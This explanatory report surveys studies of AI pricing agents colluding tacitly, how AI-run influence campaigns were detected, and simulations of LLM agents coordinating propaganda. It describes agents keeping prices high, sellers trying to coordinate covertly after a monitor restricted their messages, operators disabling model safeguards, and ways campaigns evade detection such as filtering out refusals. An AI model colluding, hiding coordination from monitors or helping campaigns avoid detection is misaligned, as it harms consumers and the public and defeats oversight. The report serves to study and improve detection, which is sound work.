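The Q-learning results may have limited relevance to real firms. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices, and describes an experiment in which collusion broke down once programs moved from their training environment to the market.

Dou and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to financial trading. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises their simulations, in which informed traders earned more than they would under competition by underreacting to their private information. Trading harder on private information earns more at first, but it also moves the price, which reveals the information. Two traders who both hold back can therefore earn more than two who compete. When they hold back, prices carry less information and other people find it harder to trade.

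Dou and colleagues identified two causes. In some markets, each trader held back because the other would otherwise retaliate. In others, the traders shared a learning bias, which *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* calls "artificial stupidity". A trader might place a large order, lose money through bad luck and never place one again. Tran and Yu found this bias in their own version of the market. Their traders went 86% of the way from competitive trading to what a cartel would choose. But when the researchers forced one trader to trade harder, the other did not react and the first gained.

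A price screen would probably miss both kinds of restraint. The only visible sign is that the traders buy and sell too little, and a supervisor couldn't tell how much they should have traded without knowing their private information.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without the long training that Q-learning requires. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools. To test how language models behave as competitors, they had two GPT-4 agents sell similar products for 300 periods. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits, and wrote down plans for later periods, but could not message each other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

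The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. One told the agents not to do anything that would undermine profits, and the other reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. Each product cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone, was 1.47, and the monopoly price was 1.92. Agents reminded about undercutting charged an average of 1.69 in the last 50 periods. The others charged considerably more, and their profits were close to the monopoly level. When the researchers repeated the version without the reminder using GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79.

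A supervisor who knew the costs would see that all these prices were too high, but in practice supervisors have to estimate costs. Under the experiment's demand formula, 1.69 would be the competitive price if each product cost about 1.25 to make, so a supervisor who overestimated costs by a quarter would see nothing wrong with that price.

Fish and colleagues found much the same in auctions. Two agents bid for an item that was worth the same to both, which in theory should drive the price up to its full value. Each agent made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when the instructions emphasised low payments, compared with 0.6% when they emphasised winning. The seller would see only low bids, which could equally mean that the bidders placed little value on the item.

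Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, studied a market in which both sides make offers and a trade happens when a buyer's bid reaches a seller's asking price. Five sellers valued each lot of metal at $80 and five buyers valued it at $100, so the researchers took the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. The sellers ran on GPT-4.1, and each session lasted 30 rounds.

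| Conditions for sellers | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 |
| Messages | $90.52 |
| Messages, with an AI monitor reading them | $86.24 |
| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 |
| Messages, with both monitor and pressure | $96.16 |

Sellers who could exchange messages planned together more often and asked for higher prices, and their asking prices became more similar over time. A screen for closely bunched asking prices might have detected this. A screen of trade prices would not have, because the trade price of $90.52 was barely above the competitive price and well within the margin of error. Profits would have been misleading, since sellers with messaging earned less (about $451 per session) than sellers without it (about $613), although the uncertainty was large.

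The chief executive's message threatened to decommission agents that didn't maintain healthy margins. The threat raised prices so much that any price screen would have flagged them, and the monitor made almost no difference. However, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge, the threat may have made each seller unwilling to lower its price, which would produce high and similar prices without collusion. Some sellers also kept trying to coordinate covertly after the monitor restricted their messages.

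Price screens can miss collusion in which firms divide up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to sell, and each came to concentrate on different goods without being told to. This might look like ordinary specialisation to a supervisor.

### Would anyone punish a price cut?

Fish and colleagues gave two kinds of evidence that fear of retaliation kept prices up. First, they reset their simulations to an earlier point and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which raised its next price by about 0.04. Second, they found that agents tended to follow their rival's previous price. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower, an agent given the instructions that led to higher prices tended to set its own price about 0.01 lower in the next period, which would be consistent with mild punishment.

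Tran and Yu object that prices also move together between firms that are only maximising their current profit. They found a similar relationship between prices in a language model that considered only the current period and so had no reason to punish a rival. They instead copied a simulated market mid-run, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared what happened next with the original. For example, if both agents charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original.

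The table shows results from Tran and Yu, who trained a small language model against two kinds of rival, then had each trained agent compete with a copy of itself.

| | Trained against a rival that copied its last price | Trained against a rival that often undercut it |
|---|---|---|
| Price when paired with its copy | About twice the cost | About twice the cost |
| Profit compared with competition | 1.50 times | 1.49 times |
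| Response to a 10% price cut | None | Matches it in full |
| Result for the agent that cut | Gains 0.39 of a period's competitive profit | Loses 0.18 of a period's competitive profit |

Any screen based on prices or profits would give the same result for both pairs. In the left-hand pair, either agent could have earned more by cutting its price, but had learned not to try. Only the right-hand pair enforced the high price. Even that result was fragile, since it appeared in four of nine training runs and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

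Larger models that had no special training rarely punished price cuts either. Of the nine that Tran and Yu tested as sellers, only GPT-5.2 did, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Many of the others set high prices out of habit. Tran and Yu also multiplied all the money amounts by ten for six open-weight models, testing one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. In six of the seven cases, prices moved closer to the competitive level or further from it, though a real cartel would have no reason to respond to the rescaling this way.

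Customers pay too much whether the agents are misreading their market or enforcing a cartel, but the remedy differs. Firms would gain from correcting agents that misread the market. In a cartel, the other agents would retaliate against a firm that corrected its own agent.

A supervisor might hope to tell these cases apart by reading the reasoning an agent writes before it sets a price. Lee and Park (2026) tested this with nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive*, scoring profits from 0 for competition to 1 for monopoly. With two firms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and GPT-5 scored 0.56. With three, the scores fell to 0.36 and 0.27. Most of the open-weight models scored below zero because they competed so hard that they earned less than in normal competition.

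Lee and Park conclude that a supervisor cannot rely on agents' reasoning alone. GPT-5 accurately described which competitors it was responding to, so it would have passed a check for misleading reasoning even though it kept prices high. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model in the study, wrote openly about cooperating and priced accordingly, so reading its reasoning would have exposed it. False alarms are also likely, since Tran and Yu found that open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated.

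### Competitors that use the same model

Two firms may buy their pricing agents from the same AI developer without knowing it. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this alone makes bids more alike. Each of 20 models was given three different sets of instructions, and the resulting 60 agents bid in simulated auctions. After accounting for what was publicly known about each item, the correlation between two agents' bids was 0.053 when they ran on the same model and 0.0001 when they ran on different models.

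Given enough data, these agents would fail Bajari and Ye's independence test even though they had not agreed to collude. A correlation of 0.053 is so weak that two agents would have to meet in about 1,370 auctions before *z* was likely to exceed 1.96. The road-sealing data covers only 67 tenders, but AI agents could bid in 1,370 auctions in a day. A supervisor could detect the similarity only by comparing the firms' bids with each other.

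Honest bidders' bids can be far more correlated than this. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids from 39 bidders in auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. To wrongly flag no more than 5% of honest pairs, a screen would have to ignore every correlation below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81, depending on how the data were cleaned. More data would not lower this threshold, because the bidders really do behave alike.

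Using different models may not be enough to prevent collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a larger language model with a smaller one and found that prices rose more slowly than between identical agents, but nearly as much. Agents that differed in how much they valued future profits were worse at keeping prices high, and pairing different types of algorithm disrupted coordination entirely.

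### What authorities do and propose

Authorities cannot convict a firm on a screen alone. *Missing Bids* describes screens as a way to find suspicious firms and to encourage cartel members to apply for leniency, a lighter penalty in return for a confession. The second use may fail with AI agents, because if two agents have learned to keep prices high without their owners noticing, nobody can confess.

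The US Department of Justice has responded by placing responsibility on firms. In May 2026, Daniel Glad, a senior official in criminal antitrust enforcement, said that a company cannot claim to take compliance seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. "'The model did it' is not compliance," he said, as quoted by Fish and colleagues. This position gives firms a reason to test their agents, but it doesn't settle whether tacit collusion between those agents is illegal. In Congress, Senator Amy Klobuchar and colleagues introduced a bill against algorithmic price fixing in 2024. When Gary Gensler chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises American securities markets, he raised the possibility that trading algorithms might cooperate on their own.

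Rules about what firms may tell their agents would be hard to write. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, both versions of the instructions looked harmless, but one led to much higher prices. Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions, but *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites an experiment in which a rule in the instructions was unreliable, while an enforced rule worked.

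Researchers have also proposed ways to audit the agents. Hartline and colleagues suggest checking an agent's records for "regret", meaning the extra profit it could have earned by consistently replacing one of its prices with another. An agent that keeps its price high when undercutting would be more profitable has high regret. The audit needs only one firm's data, but according to Xu and colleagues it may not detect bids that are alike because the agents share a model. Tran and Yu's forced price cuts test directly for punishment, but an authority would need a copy of the agent and a realistic replica of its market to use them.

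Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market, because similar bids can come either from conspirators or from bidders that lawfully belong to one operator. Regulators often measure concentration by summing the squares of market shares. Four equal bidders give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, but if one operator runs two of them, the sum is 0.5² + 2 × 0.25² = 0.375. In the Ethereum auctions, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators, and counting by operator instead of by identity more than tripled measured concentration. A regulator could also group competitors that use the same AI model, although firms do not usually disclose which model they use.

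Most of these proposals have been tested only in simulations, and most of the collusion they are meant to detect has been seen only in simulations too. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, found few studies of agents trading with one another in a live market. It also points out that no single firm's records are enough to determine whether agents are colluding. An authority would need records from every firm involved, including the instructions each agent received and the prices it considered but did not charge.

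## How have AI-run influence campaigns been discovered?

Collusion between AI agents has mostly appeared in simulations, but people have used AI to run influence campaigns on real platforms since at least 2023. The early cases became public because the operators made mistakes, admitted what they had done or had information leaked. AI developers, platforms and intelligence agencies have uncovered most of the later ones.

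### Slips, disclosures and leaks

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts. They named it fox8 after one of the websites it promoted. ChatGPT sometimes refused to write what the operators wanted, and the accounts posted the refusals, including the phrase "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer found the network by searching Twitter for that phrase. The search would have missed an operator who filtered out refusals before posting, which takes only a line or two of code. Software for recognising AI-written text could not reliably tell the network's accounts from human ones.

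An experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich became known because they disclosed it. Over about four months, they posted more than a thousand AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some comments were written in the voice of invented people, such as a trauma counsellor, and the forum's members did not know they were arguing with a program. The researchers then wrote to the moderators, who told the members in April 2025. Reddit said it had detected many of the accounts.

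Leaked internal documents indicated that GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). An opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) linked GoLaxy's public AI platform to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model.

### Campaigns run by agents

In September 2026, The New York Times reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had let AI agents run influence campaigns almost by themselves. According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the article, the groups built the agents from downloaded Chinese open-weight models, in most cases after turning off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from opening a fake account. Hundreds of these agents then opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled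 them with false posts about politics and current events, and coordinated what the accounts said.

US officials described this as one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign. The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) is slightly more cautious in its summary, which says the agents handled nearly the entire process. People with knowledge of the campaigns considered them crude. US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups, and the two Israeli ones to private firms.

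One of those firms was IntelEye, which former employees of the spyware company NSO Group founded in Tel Aviv in 2023. A US security official said its agents had created thousands of accounts, which joined discussions of the coming Israeli election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye denies running influence campaigns. The Jerusalem Post reports that its co-founder Maor Sellek called the work defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. He said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to agents, that only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments had not been very successful.

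An operator might post on both sides of an election as a test, but also to inflame an argument or build up accounts for later clients. The two versions also differ on what the agents could do. If IntelEye bought its accounts, its agents did not have to get past the platforms' checks on new accounts, which is probably the hardest step to automate.

### Two descriptions of an Iranian network

The Iranian campaign closely resembles the 35-account network aimed at Americans that Meta had described a month earlier.

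| | The New York Times' sources | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | Ordinary Americans in major cities | Activists, students and designers in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta |
| Posts | Popular memes and anti-Republican views | Memes, anti-Republican views, immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict |
| Approach to public figures | Tagged journalists and politicians | Tagged journalists and politicians |
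| Followers | Nearly 80,000 | About 79,400 on Instagram |
| When | Active in the first half of 2026 | In a report mainly on the first half of 2026 |
| Who opened the accounts | AI agents | Not stated |
| Role of AI | Agents ran the accounts | AI made some of the content |

These are almost certainly the same network, but the newspaper's sources claim much more automation than Meta does. Meta describes human operators who used fake personas, and says only that AI generated some of the posts. In the same report, it says it has not yet seen threat actors use agents "extensively at scale". The newspaper quotes Meta's remark that AI is now part of systems that create and distribute content with little human help, but Meta was describing automated workflows in general, and its example was the Israeli "Mother-Child" network, not the Iranian one.

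Both descriptions could be accurate. Meta can see what an account does, but not whether a person or a program on a private computer in Iran is controlling it. US intelligence agencies may have had information about that computer. However, a handful of people could easily run 35 accounts by hand. According to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, the operators also sent direct messages to prominent politicians and news outlets proposing to work together, and none agreed. Either agents or people could have written those messages. The public evidence for the network's origin and following is fairly good, but the evidence that agents ran it comes from unnamed officials and researchers.

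### What AI developers can see

A platform usually encounters an operation after its posts have started circulating. If the operators use a commercial AI model, the model's developer may see them choosing targets and drafting the material beforehand, as well as paperwork they never meant to publish.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation that was visible mainly through the reports its operators wrote. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write these reports to an unidentified superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign content. The reports described the Social Research Center, a supposed research organisation in Latin America that the operators seem to have controlled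 through an invented woman called Mia Clark. Much of their activity aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and some aimed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

A platform would have struggled to find the center from what it published. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center recruited people in Latin America, who apparently did research in good faith and did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what the center published seems to have been their own work. A platform that examined their accounts would have found real people with ordinary devices and histories. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that the reports revealed details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

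OpenAI also found an Iranian operation that invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Its operators, too, used ChatGPT for internal reports.

Such reports are useful evidence of who did what, but less reliable evidence of success, because their writers want to impress their superiors. They are surprisingly common. WEKU (2025) reported that an earlier operation, which OpenAI called Sneer Review, used ChatGPT to write a performance review of how its staff had set up and run the operation. It also used ChatGPT to write critical comments about a Taiwanese game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party, and then a long article claiming that the game had met with widespread backlash. OpenAI could see that the comments and the article came from the same users,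 but someone who saw only the texts themselves might have thought that each confirmed the other.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model, Claude. The table shows how the company found each operation and how far it spread, as rated on the Breakout Scale. The scale runs from one, for material confined to a single community on one platform, to six, for the widest public exposure.

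| Operation | How Anthropic found it | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operator supplying a radio station in the Central African Republic | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project | 4 |
| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | Own investigation | 2 |
| Turkish company selling election manipulation in Malaysia | Own detection systems | 2 |
| Four people producing copy for Russian state media | Own detection systems | Not rated |
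| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Own investigation | 3 |
| One person making fake news for rural Bangladesh | Own investigation | 3 |
| People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Own investigation | 2 |
| One person writing political posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | 1 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates | Own investigation | 3 |

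Operators who took care to hide their activity elsewhere often revealed it in their conversations with Claude. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the Iranian users connected through VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers. But they named their locations, institutions and jobs in conversation and asked for documents with their institutions' branding. The person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts but wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

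Anthropic could also see connections that the operators had hidden from the public. The French agency's news sites appeared to be independent newsrooms, took opposite political positions in different countries, and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic traced roughly 70 of the sites to a single Claude account, partly because they shared hosting. Several sites had also left a public clue by publishing almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another.

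The Iranian opposition group's operation left fewer traces of that kind because its members did not share account infrastructure or visibly coordinate with one another. They all used the same AI agent platform, which stored instructions in long-term memory files, including banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. These instructions allowed the agent to produce consistent material without someone directing each session. Anthropic did, however, find the same playbook in every workspace.

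None of the nine operations ran entirely without people. The one in Bangladesh probably came closest, though a person designed the process and chose whom to attack. A program prompted Claude for a fixed batch of 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 descriptions of images. The operator turned the results into audio and video, and another program scheduled the videos for YouTube a month ahead.

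Anthropic cannot see what an operation does with material after it leaves Claude, so it has to rely on public posts and other companies to find out. For example, the Turkish company used Claude to build dashboards for about a thousand fake X accounts. One dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for a senior Malaysian official, but Anthropic could not verify those figures because they came from the company's own software.

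### Operators who run their own models

Developers can see all this only because the operators send them every request. When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude, the developer receives the text on its servers and can examine it together with the account's registration and connection records. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can keep every request on a private computer. As Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, pointed out to The New York Times, no company can then shut the system down. The operator can also modify the model so that it rarely refuses, which would prevent the mistake that exposed fox8.

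Operators who run private models sometimes use public ones too, which can expose their campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a Chinese programme of what it calls "Cyber Special Operations". According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Details Chinese State-Linked AI Operation Targeting Dissidents and Foreign Officials*, the programme involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local machines. OpenAI could see details of the programme because a user linked to the Chinese authorities uploaded status reports to ChatGPT and asked for help editing them, instead of using a local model.

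Other operators have asked commercial models for help running their campaigns. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that requested code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. The operators also had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed how they tried to stay hidden. A capable open-weight model can do this work too, so operators have less and less reason to expose themselves by using commercial models.

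Even when operators use only commercial models, each developer may see only part of their activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an operation Anthropic exposed was linked to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published its findings in detail.

When a campaign runs entirely on private models, investigators have to rely on the accounts' public activity, platform records, intelligence work and leaks.

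### Meta's case for behavioural detection

Meta argues that accounts' behavior is still enough to find them, though it accepts that operators' use of AI has changed a great deal within a year. Operators used to generate little more than profile photographs, but now create whole personas with matching videos, biographies and research articles, as the operators of the fake Burke Institute did. Some have connected AI models to software that writes and posts material automatically. Many also make videos, including talking heads, cartoons and advertisements, but forensic analysis could still show that these were AI-generated in most of the cases Meta reviewed.

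The "Mother-Child" network shows why better writing might not be enough to hide an operation. AI tailored each comment to its post, so investigators could not simply search for repeated text. But the automated accounts had to keep commenting on the same main accounts, a pattern that became more visible as they commented more. Meta says it found the network while investigating suspicious activity in the region, but does not say whether this pattern led to the discovery.

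Meta concludes that behavioural detection remains effective because, even with AI, operators struggle to fully hide their behaviour and technical traces. It expects operators to compete more on scale and speed, and describes the defenders' advantage as "likely not indefinite".

### The networks nobody caught

Meta's report covers only the networks it caught, so it cannot show what share of AI-run operations Meta's methods detect. A list of successes can also be misleading. Suppose a platform catches half of the 80 networks run by people and a tenth of the 20 run by agents. If the number of agent-run networks doubles over the next year and the platform becomes half as good at catching them, it will still catch two, and its reports will show no sign of the increase.

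| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Human-run networks caught | 40 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Agent-run networks caught | 2 of 20 | 2 of 40 |
| Agent-run networks missed | 18 | 38 |

The platform could report in both years that it found 42 networks, all through their behaviour, and that agents ran only about 5% of them. But the number of agent-run networks it missed would have more than doubled.

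One reply is that other investigators would notice if Meta were missing many campaigns. Statisticians can compare two separate searches to estimate how much both have missed. Suppose a platform finds 40 networks and an AI developer finds 20, with ten on both lists. The platform has found half of the developer's networks. If it has also found half of all networks, there are about 80 in total. The two lists together contain 50, so about 30 remain undiscovered.

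Nobody has published the figures for such an estimate, and they would be hard to interpret. The method assumes that the searches are independent, but companies pass tips to each other, which increases the overlap between their lists and lowers the estimate of missed networks. A developer also cannot see campaigns on private models, so its list would leave out the networks that are most in doubt. Individual cases still show gaps in detection. Meta found the Burke Institute's accounts only after reviewing information from OpenAI, even though the operators had bought advertising from Meta.

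Two Six Technologies, a contractor that studied Russian and Chinese influence accounts on X, found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country from 2024 to 2026. The number of accounts did not increase much, and the number of posts fell by half. The operators were reusing old accounts rather than having agents open many new ones. The company suggests that the operators may lack the skills to use agents this way, or that X may be protected well enough to prevent it. This is some evidence against a large, hidden increase in agent-run accounts from these two countries. But the study could count only accounts that it recognised as part of a campaign, a limitation it shares with Meta's report.

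A campaign can reach a large audience without attracting attention, so a missed campaign is not necessarily harmless. For example, OpenAI placed the Social Research Center operation in Category Five, the highest rating it has given to any operation it has disrupted, yet it was the operators' own reports that tied the campaigns to Russia. Testing detectors on planted accounts is the most direct way to measure what they miss.

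### Do the campaigns change anyone's mind?

DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, grants that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but questions whether the campaigns influence public opinion. Most of the available evidence is about reach, which is necessary for influence but doesn't establish it, because many people see posts and ignore them.

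By that measure, most of the known campaigns failed. Anthropic found that most of the content it discovered drew little or no real engagement. In June 2026, OpenAI described a Chinese campaign that used local worries about energy prices to stir up opposition to American data centres, and found no sign that it had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. A related campaign falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI rated it Category One because it stayed on X and most of its posts got little or no response. The Burke Institute did slightly better, reaching the low end of Category Three according to the Council on Foreign Relations, though most of its posts had few views.

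AI makes material cheaper to produce but does not provide an audience. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) describes research on AI-enabled operations that points to faster production on a larger scale. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told NPR (2025) that operators still struggle to reach people credibly. The "Mother-Child" arrangement used automated comments to try to solve this problem. Nimmo also warned that campaigns can fail for years and then suddenly break out if nobody is watching.

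Campaigns have reached larger audiences when they used an existing outlet. In the Central African Republic, Radio Lengo Songo broadcast the Russian operator's material every day, and local news outlets repeated it. The Iranian network aimed at Americans is a partial exception, because it built its own following. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that the engagement was "meaningful but limited". Many followers may have come for the memes, and it is unknown how many changed their views.

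Experiments suggest that AI can persuade people who do pay attention. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI. The site published more after the change, and in a survey experiment its AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as its earlier ones. In *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026), guest David Rand of Cornell University discusses research in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences between candidates. The Zurich researchers' draft paper reported that their AI comments changed users' minds at least three times as often as human comments, though members of that forum have asked to hear opposing arguments.

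These results are more relevant to agents that hold conversations, and probably do not carry over to a meme or a one-line comment in a crowded feed. The Iranian opposition group's operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and imitate his style, then used it to discuss politics with his contacts, who apparently thought they were talking to him. Such an operation could influence a few dozen people considerably while ranking very low on a scale of public reach. Anthropic could not establish how much real engagement the operation's amplification accounts attracted, and reports no measure of whether the conversations changed anyone's views.

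Some campaigns target a small audience rather than the public. The campaign linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver at the United Nations Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech should mention the Emirates. It also compiled files on UN experts who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan. Anthropic could not confirm whether any of this material reached its intended audience. Even if it did, follower and view counts would not show whether it had worked.

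## Do AI agents coordinate when nobody tells them how?

In known campaigns, people usually decided how the agents would work. For example, the operators linked to the Iranian opposition wrote a playbook for their agents. A campaign would take much less effort if agents given only a goal could work out the tactics themselves. It might also be harder to trace, because investigators would have no playbook to find.

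### Ten campaigners among forty users

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on a simulated social network that resembled X. All 50 users were AI agents running on Llama 3.3, an open-weight model. Ten were campaign agents, told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that nobody else knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users with profiles taken from real Twitter accounts, and 20 of these agents shared the campaign's politics. In each of 50 rounds, the agents saw up to 100 posts and could write, comment, repost, follow someone or stay silent.

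The researchers compared three conditions:

- Goal only. Each campaign agent knew its task but not which other accounts were campaigning.
- Known teammates. Each agent also had a list of the other nine.
- Joint planning. Every five rounds, the agents also reviewed their results in private and proposed three tactics each. A separate agent ranked the proposals and sent the top five back to the group.

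They ran each condition three times. The published version (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used ten runs per condition, which changed the campaign agents' averages in this table by no more than 0.03.

| | Goal only | Known teammates | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network density | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45 to 0.47 |
| Likeness of posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.64 |
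| Shared reposting | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

An agent forms a link when it comments on or reposts another agent in its group, and density is the proportion of possible links that are made. Ten agents have 90 possible links, since each can respond to nine others, so a density of 0.75 means about 68 links. Likeness measures how similar the agents' posts are in meaning. Shared reposting measures how much two agents repost the same items, with more weight for rarely reposted ones.

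The hashtag appeared in 42% of original posts when the campaign agents knew only their goal, 47% when they knew their teammates and 54% when they planned together. These percentages include the campaign agents' own posts. The 42% figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between runs, so the rise to 47% could easily be chance. The published version repeats the three-run hashtag figures exactly, including the standard deviations, so they probably do not include the extra runs.

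Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents that knew their teammates coordinated nearly as well as those that planned together. Their figures on whom the agents reposted support this. Campaign agents directed 96% of their reposts at one another when they knew their teammates and 95% when they also planned, compared with 83% when they knew only the goal. The conclusion fits what the agents posted less well. Knowing teammates made their posts more alike, but only a fifth as much as planning did, and increased shared reposting about three eighths as much.

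### An order to coordinate

According to the paper, the conditions differed only in the information available to the agents. But the prompts in its appendix show that the second condition also told agents that they "must actively coordinate" with the people on the list and that coordination was "not optional". The experiment therefore cannot show whether a list of names would have been enough without this order.

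The goal-only condition is a better test, and agents in it did find one another. Each directed 83% of its reposts at fellow campaigners, who made up only nine of the other 49 accounts. The hashtag probably explains this. At first only campaign agents used it, so an agent looking for posts that would spread the hashtag would mostly find its teammates' posts, even though nobody had described the hashtag as a way to identify them.

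Ten copies of one model, all instructed to praise the same candidate, would write similar posts even if they never saw each other's work. This simpler cause probably explains some of the similarity between the posts. The study could have measured this effect with a control group of campaign agents that could not see one another, but it did not include one.

The agents also reacted to one another. One agent that could identify its teammates justified reposting a message on the grounds that several of them had already engaged with it. Nobody had specified that tactic, although the prompt had instructed the agent to consider how to support or build on its teammates' activity.

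Density is also less informative in small groups, because nearly every agent ends up linked to every other. The researchers therefore ran a larger simulation with 100 campaign agents among 500 users. Each agent had only a 4% chance of acting in any of the 300 rounds, so density was much lower, at 0.028 with a goal only, 0.044 with known teammates and 0.048 with joint planning. With a goal only, a typical campaign agent was linked to about three others. The pattern across conditions was similar to that in the smaller simulation, but the paper does not report how much these results would vary between runs. Campaign agents made up a fifth of the users in both simulations, a far larger share than on a real platform.

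### Agents with no reason to hide

The agents in the simulated campaign scored about three times as high as ordinary agents on shared reposting, a signal that existing detectors use. The researchers think platforms could detect such campaigns from how accounts behave together, even if each post looks genuine (Ballon, 2026, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*). But one of them, Luca Luceri, warns in the same article that automated campaigns could be much harder to detect. The researchers did not run a detector, so the study doesn't settle how detectable these campaigns are. The higher average score also doesn't show how many genuine users a detector would wrongly flag.

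The campaign agents also had no reason to avoid detection. The simulated network had no moderators and never suspended anyone, and the prompts did not mention staying inconspicuous. Orlando and colleagues did not study agents that were trying to avoid detection, which might repost their teammates less often, wait before responding or spend most of their time on unrelated subjects.

Other simulations include some concealment, but their designers built it in. Antonakaki and Ioannidis hid the messages of their planted Telegram campaigns among ordinary posts. Each channel published ten of these ordinary posts a day, which imitated a real channel's voice and commented on that day's news. *IO Factory* (2026) simulates campaigns in which a hidden manager program guides accounts that look unconnected. It is unclear whether agents that knew only a goal would think of hiding their coordination, or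 could hide it without a common plan.

### Bursts of activity on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social site where AI agents post, comment and vote, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) recorded 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments there between 28 January and 26 February 2026.

They counted a coordination episode whenever at least five agents commented on or upvoted the same item within ten minutes, and they merged overlapping episodes. If five agents comment on a post at 12:00, 12:02, 12:03, 12:07 and 12:09, that is a nine-minute episode. A sixth agent's comment at 12:12 would extend it to twelve minutes, because the five comments from 12:02 to 12:12 form a second episode that overlaps the first.

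Mukherjee and colleagues found 5,479 episodes on posts, with an average of 8.8 agents each, and 98% of the episodes lasted less than a day. These short durations are weak evidence about the agents, because the rule makes long episodes almost impossible. An episode could last a day only if bursts of five agents kept overlapping for 24 hours. The reported durations are also hard to reconcile. The paper gives an average of four minutes, but if the remaining 1.67% of episodes lasted at least a day, the average would be at least 24 minutes.

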